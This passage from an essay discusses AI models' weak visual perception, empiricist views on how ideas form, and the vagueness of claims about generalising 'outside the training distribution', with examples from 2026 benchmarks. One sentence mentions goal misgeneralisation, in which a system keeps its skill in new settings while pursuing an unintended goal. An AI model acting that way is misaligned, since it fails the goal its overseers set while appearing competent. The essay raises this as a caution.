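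- In *HumanSightBench* (2026), 16% of 2,876 visual questions defeated all eight models in all three runs. GPT-6-Astra, which the researchers added later, came first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but trailed another model on colour perception.
- *Lost in Perception* (2026) gave models correct written descriptions of the diagrams in physics and geometry problems they had failed. They then solved a substantial share of them. None of the five models was among the strongest of its time.

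Classical empiricists expected a mind that saw badly to reason badly about anything it had learned by seeing. These models can reason well about such things despite their weak vision, because they got most of their abstractions from text written by people who had seen them. Their weak vision therefore doesn't refute the view that human ideas start with the senses, but it does make them poor guides to how a child's mind develops.

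It also matters which part of perception is weak. Buckner's account concerns how a mind sorts things into categories despite nuisance variation, and a model that miscounts the mugs has usually recognised them as mugs. It makes mistakes about which mug has steam or which ones it has already counted, and those questions depend on position. A model that has learned to ignore such details, because they made no difference to most of its training, may no longer represent the information it needs to answer. That would explain why further reasoning helps so little, since reasoning can't recover the missing information.

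People solve some visual tasks by looking again. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested tasks that require this, such as counting separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 (10.6%). Stronger models have appeared since the paper came out in July, so the exact gap is out of date, but the difference in method may last longer. Many models turn a picture into a fixed set of numbers once and then reason about those numbers, whereas a person's attention determines what she sees next.

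Differences in feedback are probably another cause of this weakness. A computer can check a proof, but people who write captions rarely mention what is absent from an image, such as steam from a mug. If so, better training could largely remove the weakness, and how quickly models came to do well on the first two versions of ARC is a reason to expect that it will.

### What "outside the training distribution" leaves open

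Where a machine can easily check the answer, systems that combine learning with search will probably keep producing results that nobody has written down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky adds that a week before the proof, forecasters had expected it in 2035. The example of the planets suggests that a system trained only to predict may become excellent at it without finding the causes someone would need to know to change the outcome, unless its biases or its own experiments push it towards them. Success on a hard task is also little guarantee of success on an easier one, so a high average score is a poor reason to trust a system with work in which every answer must be right. A system may also keep its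 skill in new situations without pursuing the intended goal, as with the program that ran past the coin.

Predictions about what AI will do "outside its training distribution" are harder to assess because the phrase has several meanings. On the most literal reading, a new case is inside the distribution if it lies between the training cases, as Hume's missing shade of blue does. But in 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun showed that in a space of more than about a hundred dimensions, new samples almost never lie between the old ones, even when they come from the same source. By that standard, every image classifier that works on new photographs is extrapolating.

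Whether a case is new also depends on how we describe it. Suppose a network has learned to predict the temperature from hourly readings taken from Monday to Friday. If its input is the number of hours since the start of Monday, noon on Saturday is hour 132, which is beyond the range of its training data. If its input is the time of day, noon on Saturday is 12 o'clock, which appears in the data five times, so the network doesn't need to extrapolate. Much of what looks like bold extrapolation in people may be finding a description that makes a new case familiar, as Newton did when he explained the fall of an apple and the orbit of the moon with the same law.

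This vagueness makes both sides' claims hard to refute. A sceptic can always say that a success fell within the training distribution, since some text somewhere used similar methods, and an enthusiast can say that almost any correct answer went beyond it. A claim becomes testable when researchers specify how the new cases differ from the training data, keep such cases out of training, and say beforehand what would count as success. For example, they could train a network on planets that orbit a single star and test it on planets that orbit two. Researchers can do this with models they train themselves, but rarely with the strongest commercial models, because the companies don't publish their training data.
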